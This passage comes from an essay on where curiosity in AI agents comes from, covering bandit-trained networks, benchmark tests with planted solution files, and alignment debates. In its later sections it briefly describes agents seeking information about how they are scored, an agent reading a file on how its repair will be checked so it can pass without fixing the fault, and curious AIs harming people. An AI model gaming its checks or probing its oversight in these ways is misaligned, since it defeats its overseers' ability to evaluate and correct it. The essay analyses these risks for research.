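What these networks learn seems closely fitted to their training. When Wang and his co-authors trained networks on pairs of machines whose reward probabilities always added up to one, the networks did worse on unrelated pairs than networks trained on unrelated pairs. With linked machines, a run of failures on one suggests that the other is better, so there is no need to try both. The networks may therefore have done worse because they wrongly treated the unrelated machines as linked, rather than because they lacked a motive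 to learn. Some training also carries over to new tasks. In a household game, agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81 and 50 percent of the time on two kinds of chore that they had not trained on, compared with 58 and 36 percent for agents given ordinary training.

Distinguishing a habit from a desire would require changing the value of the information while keeping the rest of the task the same. Three changes would be enough in the task with the eleven machines.

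| Change | Habit | Information as a means | Information for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative machine moves, and a label marks it | Pulls number eleven | Pulls the labelled machine | Pulls the labelled machine |
| The agent gets only one pull | Pulls the informative machine | Pulls an ordinary machine | Pulls the informative machine, if the answer is worth more than 0.85 coins to it |
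| The agent sees the 5-coin machine beforehand | Pulls the informative machine | Pulls the 5-coin machine | Pulls the 5-coin machine |

The network would need earlier practice with labels, shorter games and advance hints, or it might fail because it didn't understand the change. But it should first see any of these together with an informative machine during the test. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rentschler and Roberts ran an experiment like this. Until someone does, the safest reading is that task reward can produce information-seeking that increases reward in the training tasks. This behavior may be a reflex or something more flexible.

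Whether the last column is empty depends on the training tasks, even though a task reward gives no credit for useless knowledge. If gathering information raised the total reward in every training task, a network that weighs the value of information and one that always seeks it would earn the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour either. Training could then leave the agent with a preference for information for its own sake, which would show only when it spent its last pull on the eleventh machine.

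## Tests of curiosity in language models

The task reward was the only possible source of information-seeking in the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on slot machines. A commercial language model goes through several kinds of training, any of which could make it act curious. Unlike a rat, it can also talk about itself, but this helps less in testing for curiosity than one might hope.

### Where a model's curiosity could come from

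A language model first learns to predict text, and human text is full of people who ask questions, check odd results and follow up clues. To predict what such a person writes next, the model has to write as a curious person would. This curiosity would be emergent, because nobody specified it as a goal. It might also be only a manner of writing, just as a novelist can write a convincing detective without sharing the detective's curiosity.

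Training on tasks could give a language model something more like a motive. For example, LaMer's model traded some early success for better results on later attempts.

Developers can also add a curiosity reward when training a language model, as they do for programs that play video games. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses two methods of this kind. Curiosity-Driven Exploration gives the model a bonus for answers with high perplexity, to which the model itself assigns a low probability. An answer has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives each token a probability of one half, and a perplexity of 20, which earns a larger bonus, if it gives each token a probability of one in twenty. The other method, CoVo, combines a similar bonus with a reward based on how consistent the model's lines of reasoning are.

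Amayuelas and colleagues object that these bonuses measure the model's own output rather than anything it learns. The programs that Pathak and colleagues built earned rewards when they failed to predict what the game would do next, so they had to explore. A language model could in principle earn a perplexity bonus by stating a familiar fact in an unusual way. The bonus may still be useful, since varied answers broaden the search for a good one, but it instills a preference for variety.

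A developer can train a model to fit a description of the character it wants. Anthropic first did this with its Claude 3 model, using a method it calls character training, because it wanted the model to have "richer traits like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Anthropic now sets out its intentions in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that plays a central part in training. A forum post, *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*, lists curiosity among the intellectual virtues that the document names. *Personal thoughts on Opus 4.5's soul document* (Weiss, 2026) quotes an earlier text of the same kind, which encourages Claude to approach its own existence "with curiosity and openness".

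Curiosity from this source counts as built in, because Anthropic specified it in advance. The text that Weiss quotes, however, describes Claude's character as emerging through training, and in the constitution Anthropic hopes that good behaviour will "emerge" from Claude's judgment and character. This is mostly a difference in usage. Anthropic means that training forms a character from which particular behaviours follow without a rule for each one, whereas the question here is whether the developer specified the trait in advance.

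Developers may not succeed in giving a model the traits they want. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution it wrote for Claude. Training also acts on what a model writes and does, so it could produce replies that sound curious without giving the model a desire to learn.

A finished model may have been through all of this, so one curious reply is little evidence of where the curiosity came from. Observing what models do when they come across something worth investigating is more useful.

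### Answers left in plain view

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested language models for what they call environmental curiosity, the capability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. They left the answers where the models would find them in three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Terminal-Bench has tasks done by typing commands, SWE-Bench Verified has real software faults to repair, and AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated apps, such as managing emails.

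In the first two, the researchers put a file named solution.sh, containing a complete solution, in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the list that agents see when they ask for help, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They gave each model ten attempts at every problem. They counted an agent as having seen the solution if the file or command appeared on its screen, and as having used it if any of the agent's own commands referred to it.

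| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | gpt-oss-120b's success, no solution present | gpt-oss-120b's success, solution present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. The most extreme result came from gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, where it encountered the note in 97.5 percent of runs and used the command in 0.5 percent.

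These agents did badly even by the standard of Good's theorem, which requires no curiosity beyond what serves the task. Opening the file takes one command and could complete the task, so an agent that pursued only success should nearly always have opened it.

gpt-oss-120b's 37 percent on Terminal-Bench also came from a favourable set-up, because the instructions told the agent to investigate every file it found. With plain instructions, it used the solution in 23 percent of runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29 percent, and adding "Be curious" raised it by only about another point.

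Reasoning had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11 percent of runs when it reasoned briefly before acting, 28 percent at the medium setting, and 37 percent at the high setting. This was partly because it saw the solution more often, but it also became more likely to use the solution after seeing it, with that share rising from 18 to 46 percent. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero however much the model reasoned.

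Extra tools made the agents less curious. On SWE-Bench, adding a file editor to the basic command line reduced gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17 to 11 percent in one agent program and from 16 to 8 percent in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing without looking around first. The editor also raised the success rate, which conflicts with their conclusion that whatever makes agents more curious improves their ordinary performance, though that conclusion held for the instructions they tried.

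They then fine-tuned two copies of Command A Reasoning, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. One copy trained on varied command-line jobs and the other only on AppWorld chores. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved more problems on the first attempt (44 percent against 35) but used the solution less often (3.7 percent against 6.3). With ten attempts, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more.

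Engländer and colleagues infer that narrow training suppresses curiosity. Their evidence is limited because they compared the copies with each other, not with the original model. A third copy, trained only on software repair, also used the solutions on SWE-Bench more often than the broadly trained copy (21 percent versus 15 percent). A safer conclusion is that an agent investigates the kinds of things its training has made familiar, which fits the evidence from networks trained on slot machines.

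The researchers also tried to train the agents to use the solutions more, but none of their three methods worked. One method removed files in the middle of a job and later put them back.

### Scruples or inattention

An agent might also leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating. A student who finds the answer key on the teacher's desk may choose not to read it, but that doesn't show that she lacks curiosity.

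Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents didn't use the solution because they suspected a trap. They had a language model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after it saw the solution and sort the run into one of five categories. It found no run in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 97 percent of the runs where it saw but didn't use it. On Terminal-Bench, it didn't mention the solution in 50 percent of such runs, and in another 45 percent it mentioned the solution without planning to use it.

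The judge had no category for an agent that thought using the file might be cheating. It might have put such a run under "prefers its own approach", which held at most 5 percent of runs, or under the much larger category of mentioning the solution and moving on. An agent may also have reasons that it doesn't write down.

The researchers also tried renaming solution.sh to README.md, a common name for instructions that doesn't reveal that the file contains an answer. If scruples had kept agents away from solution.sh, they should have opened README.md more often, but gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5 percent of runs, compared with 37.1 percent under the original name. In another variation, when the agent first saw the solution, it received a message asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The message gave no permission to use the file, yet use rose to 53 percent. When the instructions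 told the agent to find and run the file, use rose to 95 percent, but this could be because the agent now had permission.

Inattention therefore probably explains most of the Terminal-Bench result. This explanation is less certain for AppWorld, because the researchers did not try an innocent name there, and a command that returns the whole answer looks more like cheating than a file does. Still, the agents usually did not use or mention the command.

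The test also covers only part of what might be called curiosity. The agents constantly looked for information they expected to need, by listing files and reading help pages, but they failed to follow up a surprise. Infants of 11 months did better at this, at least when a toy seemed to pass through a wall.

These models are weaker than the best current systems. Without any planted solutions, gpt-oss-120b solved 46 percent of SWE-Bench Verified and GLM-4.7 solved 63 percent, when the best systems solved more than 80 percent. More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to investigate, so stronger models might investigate more, though heavier training on particular kinds of task could have the opposite effect. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly to want to understand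 how they were being scored, which would mean they sought information as a means to an end.

The experiment can't show when in training the inattention arose. Engländer and colleagues ask whether predicting text produces some curiosity that later training suppresses, or never produces any. A model that has only learned to predict text can't work as an agent, so researchers can't give it the same test.

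### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, argue that today's language-model agents sample rather than investigate. A model's weights are fixed during use, so it turns the text it is given into probabilities for the next token in the same way before and after it has learned something about its surroundings. Developers can make the choice of token more random, draw many answers and keep the best, or give the model extra documents, but these methods change only the model's input or how the agent selects from its output.

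They illustrate the difference with two agents that study a new material. The first thinks up various hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The second considers several rival hypotheses at once, works out what each predicts for every experiment it could run, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them. It then revises the hypotheses and chooses the next experiment in the same way.

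One paper derives five "commitments" from earlier work on artificial curiosity that an agent must meet before anyone should call it curious. It proposes behavioural tests for four of them.

| Commitment | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | It states a prediction before acting, and the researchers score it against the result |
| Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the task | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
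| It chooses actions for the improvement it expects from them | Among actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the researchers remove its internal reward for learning |
| It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context | Its accuracy survives when the researchers clear its context, but not when they also clear its stored memory |
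| It decides for itself what to investigate | None |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject somebody has given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity, in which the agent also comes up with the questions.

Most existing systems fail at least one test of curiosity. Voyager stores skills that worked and Reflexion stores notes on its failures, but neither has a part that scores its predictions, so neither can choose actions to improve those predictions. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve produce impressive research, but people set their goals.

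WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves, and chooses actions based on how badly those hypotheses predict the results. SENSEI trains a model of its environment and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery records a language model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and rewards the change. In all three systems, a designer built in the reward for learning.

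Only the third commitment describes a desire to learn in the sense used here. The first two describe an ability to learn, and the fourth describes an ability to remember. A person with severe amnesia may ask many questions and forget every answer by the next day. She would fail a test of the fourth commitment, but it would be strange to deny that she was curious.

Fixed weights don't rule out curiosity in a language model, because a fixed rule can include an instruction to gather information before acting. Wang and colleagues froze their network's weights before testing it, and it still gave up some reward to find out which slot machine paid the most.

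Amayuelas and colleagues consider a similar objection based on in-context learning. A model's predictions become more accurate as it observes more, and some researchers interpret this as the model updating its beliefs about which situation it is in. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two commitments, but they think it fails the third and fourth. It fails the third because the agent's actions depend on the task and the text in its context, not on where its predictions would improve most. It fails the fourth because the model loses what it has learned when the observations drop out of its context. They add that prompting or sampling differently can't fix either failure.

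Amayuelas and colleagues are right about the fourth commitment. Their claim about the third needs evidence, but they propose tests without running them. They cite Engländer and colleagues' work with planted solutions, but it measured whether agents used a file, not whether the agents chose actions that would improve their predictions. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend the more careful verdict that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which leaves open whether it is there. A language model is such a system, so their rule supports a weaker conclusion than the one in their title.

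Their third test is still the most promising idea in the debate. Its first half is a choice like those researchers have given to monkeys and pigeons. The second half is harder to apply because it requires an internal reward for learning that researchers can remove. A model that became curious through imitation or task reward may have no such separate reward, so it could fail the test however much it wanted to know. Researchers might find an equivalent in the model's internal workings, but for now the complete test suits built-in curiosity much better than emergent curiosity.

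### In-context learning as a measure of progress

In-context learning might help designers reward curiosity. Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation if a program has to retrain its model of the world after each observation, but a model that learns from its context needs no retraining. A designer can show the model a history with and without a certain observation and compare its predictions.

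Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, worked out when this is accurate. They imagine an environment with fixed but unknown rules. The ideal reward for an observation is its information gain, or how much it reveals about those rules. They propose a substitute that uses only the model's predictions:

reward for sₜ = Σ over later steps k of [ln p(sₖ | the history so far) − ln p(sₖ | the same history without sₜ)]

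Here sₜ is the observation at step t, and p is the probability that the model gives to what happens at step k. The reward is high if the observation makes later events easier to predict. On average, they prove, it equals

information gain + carry-over − remainder

The remainder is the information about the rules that a model could still get from sₜ if it already had all the later observations. It shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, because the later observations are eventually enough to infer the rules. The carry-over is a bigger problem. Each state of the world depends on the one before, so an observation can help predict the next one even if it contains no information about the rules.

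Suppose a light is either on or off, and at each step it has a 90 percent chance of staying as it was. The agent already knows this probability, so it has nothing left to learn. But if it misses one look at the light, it can predict the next state with only 82 percent confidence instead of 90. The agent therefore earns a reward of about 0.15 nats for each look, and it could keep watching indefinitely.

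Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward based on a finite number of the model's predictions, there is some environment where the average reward differs from the information gain. The proof covers environments in which events are partly random and depend on earlier events.

When the effect of an action doesn't depend on the current state, the carry-over disappears, and the reward approaches the information gain as the sequence grows. This is true of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the answer to a guess depends only on the guess and the secret code. In one experiment, the researchers made one colour unreliable, so that guesses containing it got partly random answers. A program rewarded for surprise then did worse than one that guessed at random, while programs rewarded for learning progress still did well. Results were much the same in noisy versions of two other environments,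 one about estimating an unknown curve and one about mixing potions.

The proofs assume a model that updates its beliefs perfectly, and Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that large language models often fall well short of this. The experiments used networks trained specially for each environment. Much of what language-model agents do also falls under the unfavourable case, since a command that changes a file affects what the next command will do.

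Amayuelas and colleagues treat this work as a step toward their third commitment. It would be a step toward built-in curiosity, because a designer must choose to reward the progress, and in-context learning only provides a way to measure it. The work is not evidence that a model with in-context learning already wants to learn.

### The questions models ask

Asking questions is the most familiar sign of curiosity in people, so researchers have also counted the questions that models ask. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) collected questions from four public sets of conversations and had a language model classify them. They counted a question as curious if it probed reasons, assumptions, alternatives or other points of view. Between 17 and 28 percent qualified. Most of the others asked for details of the task, such as the format the user wanted, or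 offered to continue.

In one of the four sets, human volunteers wrote the replies, playing the assistant, and their share of curious questions fell within the same range. The low figure may therefore reflect the assistant's role as much as anything about language models. The other replies came from older models.

The categories don't fit a desire to learn very well. "What assumptions are you making?" counts as curious, but its main purpose is to make the user think. "What topic should this be about?" doesn't count, although the model needs the answer and will presumably use it. The categories do suit the study's purpose, which was to find out when questions help users. In a survey of 50 people, most preferred a direct answer, but they more often picked the curious questions as the ones that made them want to keep thinking about the subject. Borah and her co-authors say that they are describing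 behaviour and do not attribute any inner state to the models.

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compares questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to imagine they came from those countries. The style of the models' questions varied slightly more than a third as much between countries as the style of the human questions, and it was closest to the human style for Western countries. Because the comparison measures how well models imitate other people's curiosity, it doesn't show what, if anything, the models themselves would like to know.

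In another experiment from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions from online forums, each preceded by a remark that could have prompted it. They then told the model that it was a curious agent and gave it 70 statements that invite a follow-up, such as one about a guest who walks straight into somebody's kitchen. A version whose training changed only a small add-on to the network asked a question 75 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a version whose training changed all the weights and used a somewhat different mixture of data.

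The original model, given the same instruction but no fine-tuning, generated no questions. One reply contained the words "As a curious agent, I'm intrigued", followed by a description of what Brazilian football fans do.

That reply shows that a model can easily express curiosity without asking for any information. The fine-tuned versions are not much better evidence of a motive, because they learned from examples in which a question always follows a remark. A model also gives up nothing by asking, whereas the monkeys in Blanchard's experiment gave up part of their drink for a signal, and people have risked an electric shock for an answer. A question would be stronger evidence if the model had to use up part of a limited resource to ask it and then acted differently because of the reply.

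Models' reports about themselves have the same weakness. The discussion of the virtues in Claude's constitution includes what appears to be a model's assessment of whether it has each one, and the entry for curiosity reads "yes, strongly". The speaker doesn't agree to everything, since it denies being nonjudgmental and calls its friendliness mild. But a model trained on human writing, and then trained to fit a description that includes curiosity, would probably give this answer even if it had no desire to learn. Researchers could check such reports against behaviour, for example by testing whether the models that describe themselves as most curious are also the most likely to open an unexpected file.

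## What the origin of the drive implies for AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A desire to learn can interfere with this, because learning uses time and resources and may lead an agent to look where nobody wanted it to. The origin of the desire affects whether developers know about it and can adjust it, and when it is likely to stop.

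Some alignment researchers look to the brain for guidance because its evolution involved a problem like theirs. Genes shape how a brain learns, but the brain forms most of its concepts later. Similarly, programmers shape how a network learns before it forms its own concepts during training.

### Inborn rewards and learned desires

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series about brain-like AI (last revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. More than 90 percent of the brain, including the cortex, produces nothing useful at first and learns from experience. Genes specify the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, and this part sends rewards to the part that learns. The cortex of a squirrel and that of a person may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel comes to want buried nuts and the person comes to want social status because their brains reward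 different things.

Byrnes thinks curiosity is probably one of the inborn rewards, and that a brain-like AI would need it too. Designers would have to include a curiosity reward early in training, when the AI has not yet had a chance to learn that looking for surprises is useful. They could probably switch it off later, because an AI that already knows a great deal can have learned from experience that looking for surprises helps with tasks such as inventing a better solar cell.

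On this view, the desire to learn is innate at first, and a learned means can later replace it. That seems plausible for animals and matches the timing argument from the simulations of evolution, but it is less convincing for AI in general. Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program made some progress without a curiosity reward, and language models take in a vast amount of text before they choose any action. Byrnes limits his argument to brain-like AI, which he doesn't think includes today's language models.

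In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that genes can't directly make people fear death or care about their families. Turner infers that those desires must form through learning, with help from simpler inborn rewards. The nerves from the eyes reach the brain in a predictable place, so genes could build a circuit that responds to a cute face. They couldn't easily build one that responds to the thought of death, because each person learns that concept and its location in the brain isn't fixed. Similarly, a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would fail in people born blind, whose brain areas take on very different functions.

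Turner's examples don't include curiosity, but his argument applies to it fairly clearly. A reward for surprise or learning progress doesn't have to refer to any particular concept, which is why designers can use one formula for many games. Genes could presumably set up something similar if prediction errors appear in a predictable part of the brain. Turner's argument therefore allows an inborn desire to learn, but not one aimed at a particular subject such as chemistry. It also makes an inborn discomfort at noticing a gap in one's knowledge harder to explain, if noticing the gap requires a thought about what one doesn't know.

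Readers of Turner's post proposed several ways genes might still act on learned concepts. One reader cited newly hatched chicks, which follow any large moving thing nearby. This inborn response usually fixes on a parent, and the chick then learns to recognise that parent in detail. Turner replied that the chick responds to things it can see directly, so the example doesn't show that genes can locate a concept. Another reader argued that genes already controlled hunger and fear through the body before the cortex evolved. On this account, the cortex learns to predict those bodily signals, so a thought about a dangerous person becomes linked to the old fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked whether anyone knew that it worked for abstract concepts.

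In 2022 he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 3 to 8 percent. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 percent after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that gives rough control over where in a network something is learned. He added that it isn't clear whether genes do anything similar.

Byrnes and Turner disagree less than they might seem to. Turner and Quintin Pope later developed *shard theory*, in which human values are learned habits of response that grow out of simple inborn rewards. One of the two has written that he knows of no neuroscience on which he disagrees with Byrnes. Byrnes does differ from them over how simple the inborn rewards are. Pope and Turner call them crude, while Byrnes thinks describing them would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

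On the desire to learn, Byrnes and Turner disagree mainly about inborn interests. Byrnes worries that curiosity alone would have no direction. An AI might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in Rule 110, a simple rule for colouring cells that generates endlessly complicated patterns. He cites evidence that a newborn's brainstem directs its attention to faces and speech, and expects that AI would need something similar. Turner's argument allows for this, because a baby can see faces and hear voices.

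*The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises shard theory from the perspective of behaviour genetics, partly because genes tend to explain more of the variation in behaviour as people grow older. Byrnes finds this unsurprising because, if people differ in their inborn rewards, they may take years to find the ways of living that suit those rewards best. By the same reasoning, differences in curiosity should become more heritable with age. The uncertain evidence from great tits suggests the opposite, but a bird's behaviour in a strange room may have little to do with human interests.

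One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised rather than from the brainstem. He replied that the cortex sends signals to the brainstem, that some circuit must determine how those signals affect reward, and that assigning this circuit to one side or the other is a little arbitrary. The choice hardly matters to the question of origin, since genes would have specified the circuit in either case.

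Byrnes expects that, unless something changes, developers will give AI systems rewards unlike any animal's, such as a reward for a growing bank balance, and he thinks those systems would become dangerous as they became more capable. Turner is more hopeful, arguing that if evolution got people to care about their families without being able to locate the concept of a family, developers may be able to shape an AI's values without locating its concepts either. Both accounts imply that a developer who writes a curiosity reward has much less control over what the system becomes curious about than over the reward itself.

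### What developers can see and change

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for repairing a software fault, and each step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 1 percent. The agent comes across an unfamiliar file unrelated to the fault. A built-in curiosity reward gives it 0.5β points for reading the file, where β is a weight the developer has chosen.

Reading the file delays the repair by one step, which lowers the score by about 0.1 points. The detour is worthwhile if 0.5β is more than 0.1, which means β must be above 0.2. If β is 1, the agent should read one irrelevant file after another until the remaining ones are familiar enough to earn less than 0.1 points each. It should go straight to the repair if β is 0.01. A developer can work this out from the code before training begins, and can lower β if the agent wastes time.

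It is harder to predict what an agent will learn from such a reward. Programs trained on curiosity alone learned to stay alive, although the reward formula has no term for survival. Changing the reward's weight also has no immediate effect on a trained agent, because its habits are already in the network. If a developer follows Byrnes's suggestion and switches off the curiosity reward late in training, the agent may keep exploring out of habit, or because it has learned that exploring is useful. The current reward would then no longer explain the agent's behaviour.

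Now suppose there is no curiosity reward, but reading a different file would raise the agent's chance of a successful repair from 80 to 90 percent. Going straight to the repair is worth 8 points on average, and reading first is worth 0.99 × 9, or about 8.9, so the agent should read the file. Doubling the task reward doubles both figures and doesn't change the decision, and there is no separate curiosity weight for the developer to lower. To stop the agent from reading the file, the developer could block access to it, penalise reading it or make it useless.

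In most cases a developer would want the agent to have this motive, and it should fade once the agent has learned what it needs. But the agent decides what is useful. If the file explained how the developer was going to check the repair, reading it might help the agent pass the check without fixing the fault. Instrumental convergence worries alignment researchers because information about how people score and supervise an agent could help it with many different goals. METR thought the agents in the July 2026 incident were seeking this kind of information.

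This kind of curiosity may also take a long time to fade. Unlikely possibilities are worth checking when plenty of time is left to benefit from what turns up, so an agent that works for months would have reason to check many of them, some in places its developers didn't expect. The developers would have to infer the agent's motive from what it did, and one unexpected search could reflect a useful plan, a habit or a misunderstanding.

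A desire to learn would be harder to deal with if it began as a means to reward and became an end in itself. If an agent came to read files even when it already knew the answer, its developer would find only a task reward in the code, and the behaviour wouldn't stop when the information became useless. The informal essay *Maximal curiousity is not useful* contrasts wanting truth for the predictions it allows with a child's love of dinosaurs. While an agent's tasks reward both motives, its developers wouldn't see it move from the first to the second.

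Nobody has clearly shown that an artificial agent can start by seeking information as a means and come to value it for itself, but two theories of the brain make this seem possible. Shard theory predicts that some means will turn into lasting values. Byrnes doubts that the brain distinguishes deeply between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself, since the part that supplies rewards can reinforce both kinds of thought in the same way. If AI systems are similar, developers can't expect to find a clean boundary between the two inside the network. They would do better to test whether the agent gives up reward for information it can no longer use.

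### A theorem about exploring too much

A wasted step is a small price for curiosity, but some experiments do permanent damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents which meet a certain standard of learning will eventually run into this problem. The standard is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets the strong version if, in every environment that follows computable probabilities,

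V*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

as time goes on. Here h is everything that has happened to the agent so far, V(h) is the reward it can expect from then on, and V*(h) is what the best possible behaviour would earn from the same point. The agent doesn't have to make up for past mistakes. If it has fallen into a hole that nothing could climb out of, it counts as optimal as long as it does as well as anything could in the hole.

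The theorem also assumes that, in the real environment, the agent never reaches a state in which its expected reward stays close to the maximum forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that from some time on the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because any capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, normally has that ability.

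The proof compares the real world with an imaginary one. Suppose the agent tries something 100 times, gets no reward and gives up for good. The imaginary world has looked exactly the same up to now, but there the 101st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in both worlds and can't tell which one it is in, so it has to keep trying everything, including whatever might destroy it. If each attempt carries at least a 1 percent risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1 percent.

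One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have had to jump to find out.

The danger comes from the guarantee of asymptotic optimality, although the paper's title suggests that curiosity is the cause. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents known to be asymptotically optimal. Two of them explore by choosing the actions they expect to teach them most. The third uses Thompson sampling, which doesn't seek information, but the theorem still applies to it.

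Practical agents don't have this guarantee, so the conclusion may not apply to them. They run for a limited time, and developers often reduce their exploration as training goes on. Many also train in games or simulations that restart after a disaster. Theorists often similarly assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption is reasonable for *Super Mario Bros.* but not for an agent that can delete the only copy of a file.

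An agent that wants information only as a means can also decide to stop seeking it. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50 percent chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step after that. The agent discounts each later step by 10 percent. At the start, trying the second action once is worth about 0.59 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. The agent may be wrong to do so, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

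This agent weighs the risks of exploring only if they affect its own reward. The theorem covers any event, including disasters that hurt people but leave the agent unharmed. If an experiment would harm people without hindering the agent's goal, the agent has no instrumental reason to avoid it.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions for a while. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run Mentee will do at least as well as its mentor and will almost stop asking for help. Mentee has a built-in reason to seek information, but the mentor decides how to get it, so the exploration is safe only if the mentor acts safely. An agent learning to fly, for example, should have a pilot as its mentor.

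### Musk's proposal for a maximally curious AI

In 2023 Elon Musk suggested that curiosity could make AI safe. He proposed to make the AI at his new company, xAI, as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He thought an AI that was trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught to be good could easily flip to the opposite.

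In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander replied that he liked the spirit of the proposal and that it might be only a first draft, but he thought it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did. He pointed out that scientists find fruit flies interesting, yet the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might decide that it could learn more from simulations than from living people. Even if it began by studying how people flourish, it would eventually learn enough and move on to something else.

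The curiosity rewards that designers have used give some support to Alexander's argument. An agent rewarded for prediction errors would prefer random noise to people, as the programs stuck in front of a television did, a possibility Alexander raises himself. An agent rewarded for learning progress would ignore the noise, but it would lose interest in people as it came to understand them. A defender of Musk could answer that people keep changing, and that an AI could never study them again once they were gone. That would give a curious AI a reason to keep some people alive, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to let them live well.

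Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal reliably. Suppose developers reward it whenever it acts curious, and it searches for lost cities in Guatemala and studies the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is, and once it was powerful enough, the easiest way to be sure of that might be to empty the solar system. Turner's argument raises a similar problem for Musk. The AI would have to learn the concept of "humanity", so developers couldn't program an interest in it directly. They would have to start from something simpler, like the inborn attention to faces and speech that Byrnes describes.

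*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches the same conclusion about xAI's plan. It argues that an AI far more capable than any human would be lethal if it cared about truth above everything else, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

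These are thought experiments about an extremely powerful AI with one overriding goal. They apply much less to a system with a small curiosity reward among other aims. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it wasn't the whole alignment strategy. He proposes working first on AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible and to stop if it started dissecting people, a control he would not have if curiosity had been its goal from the beginning.
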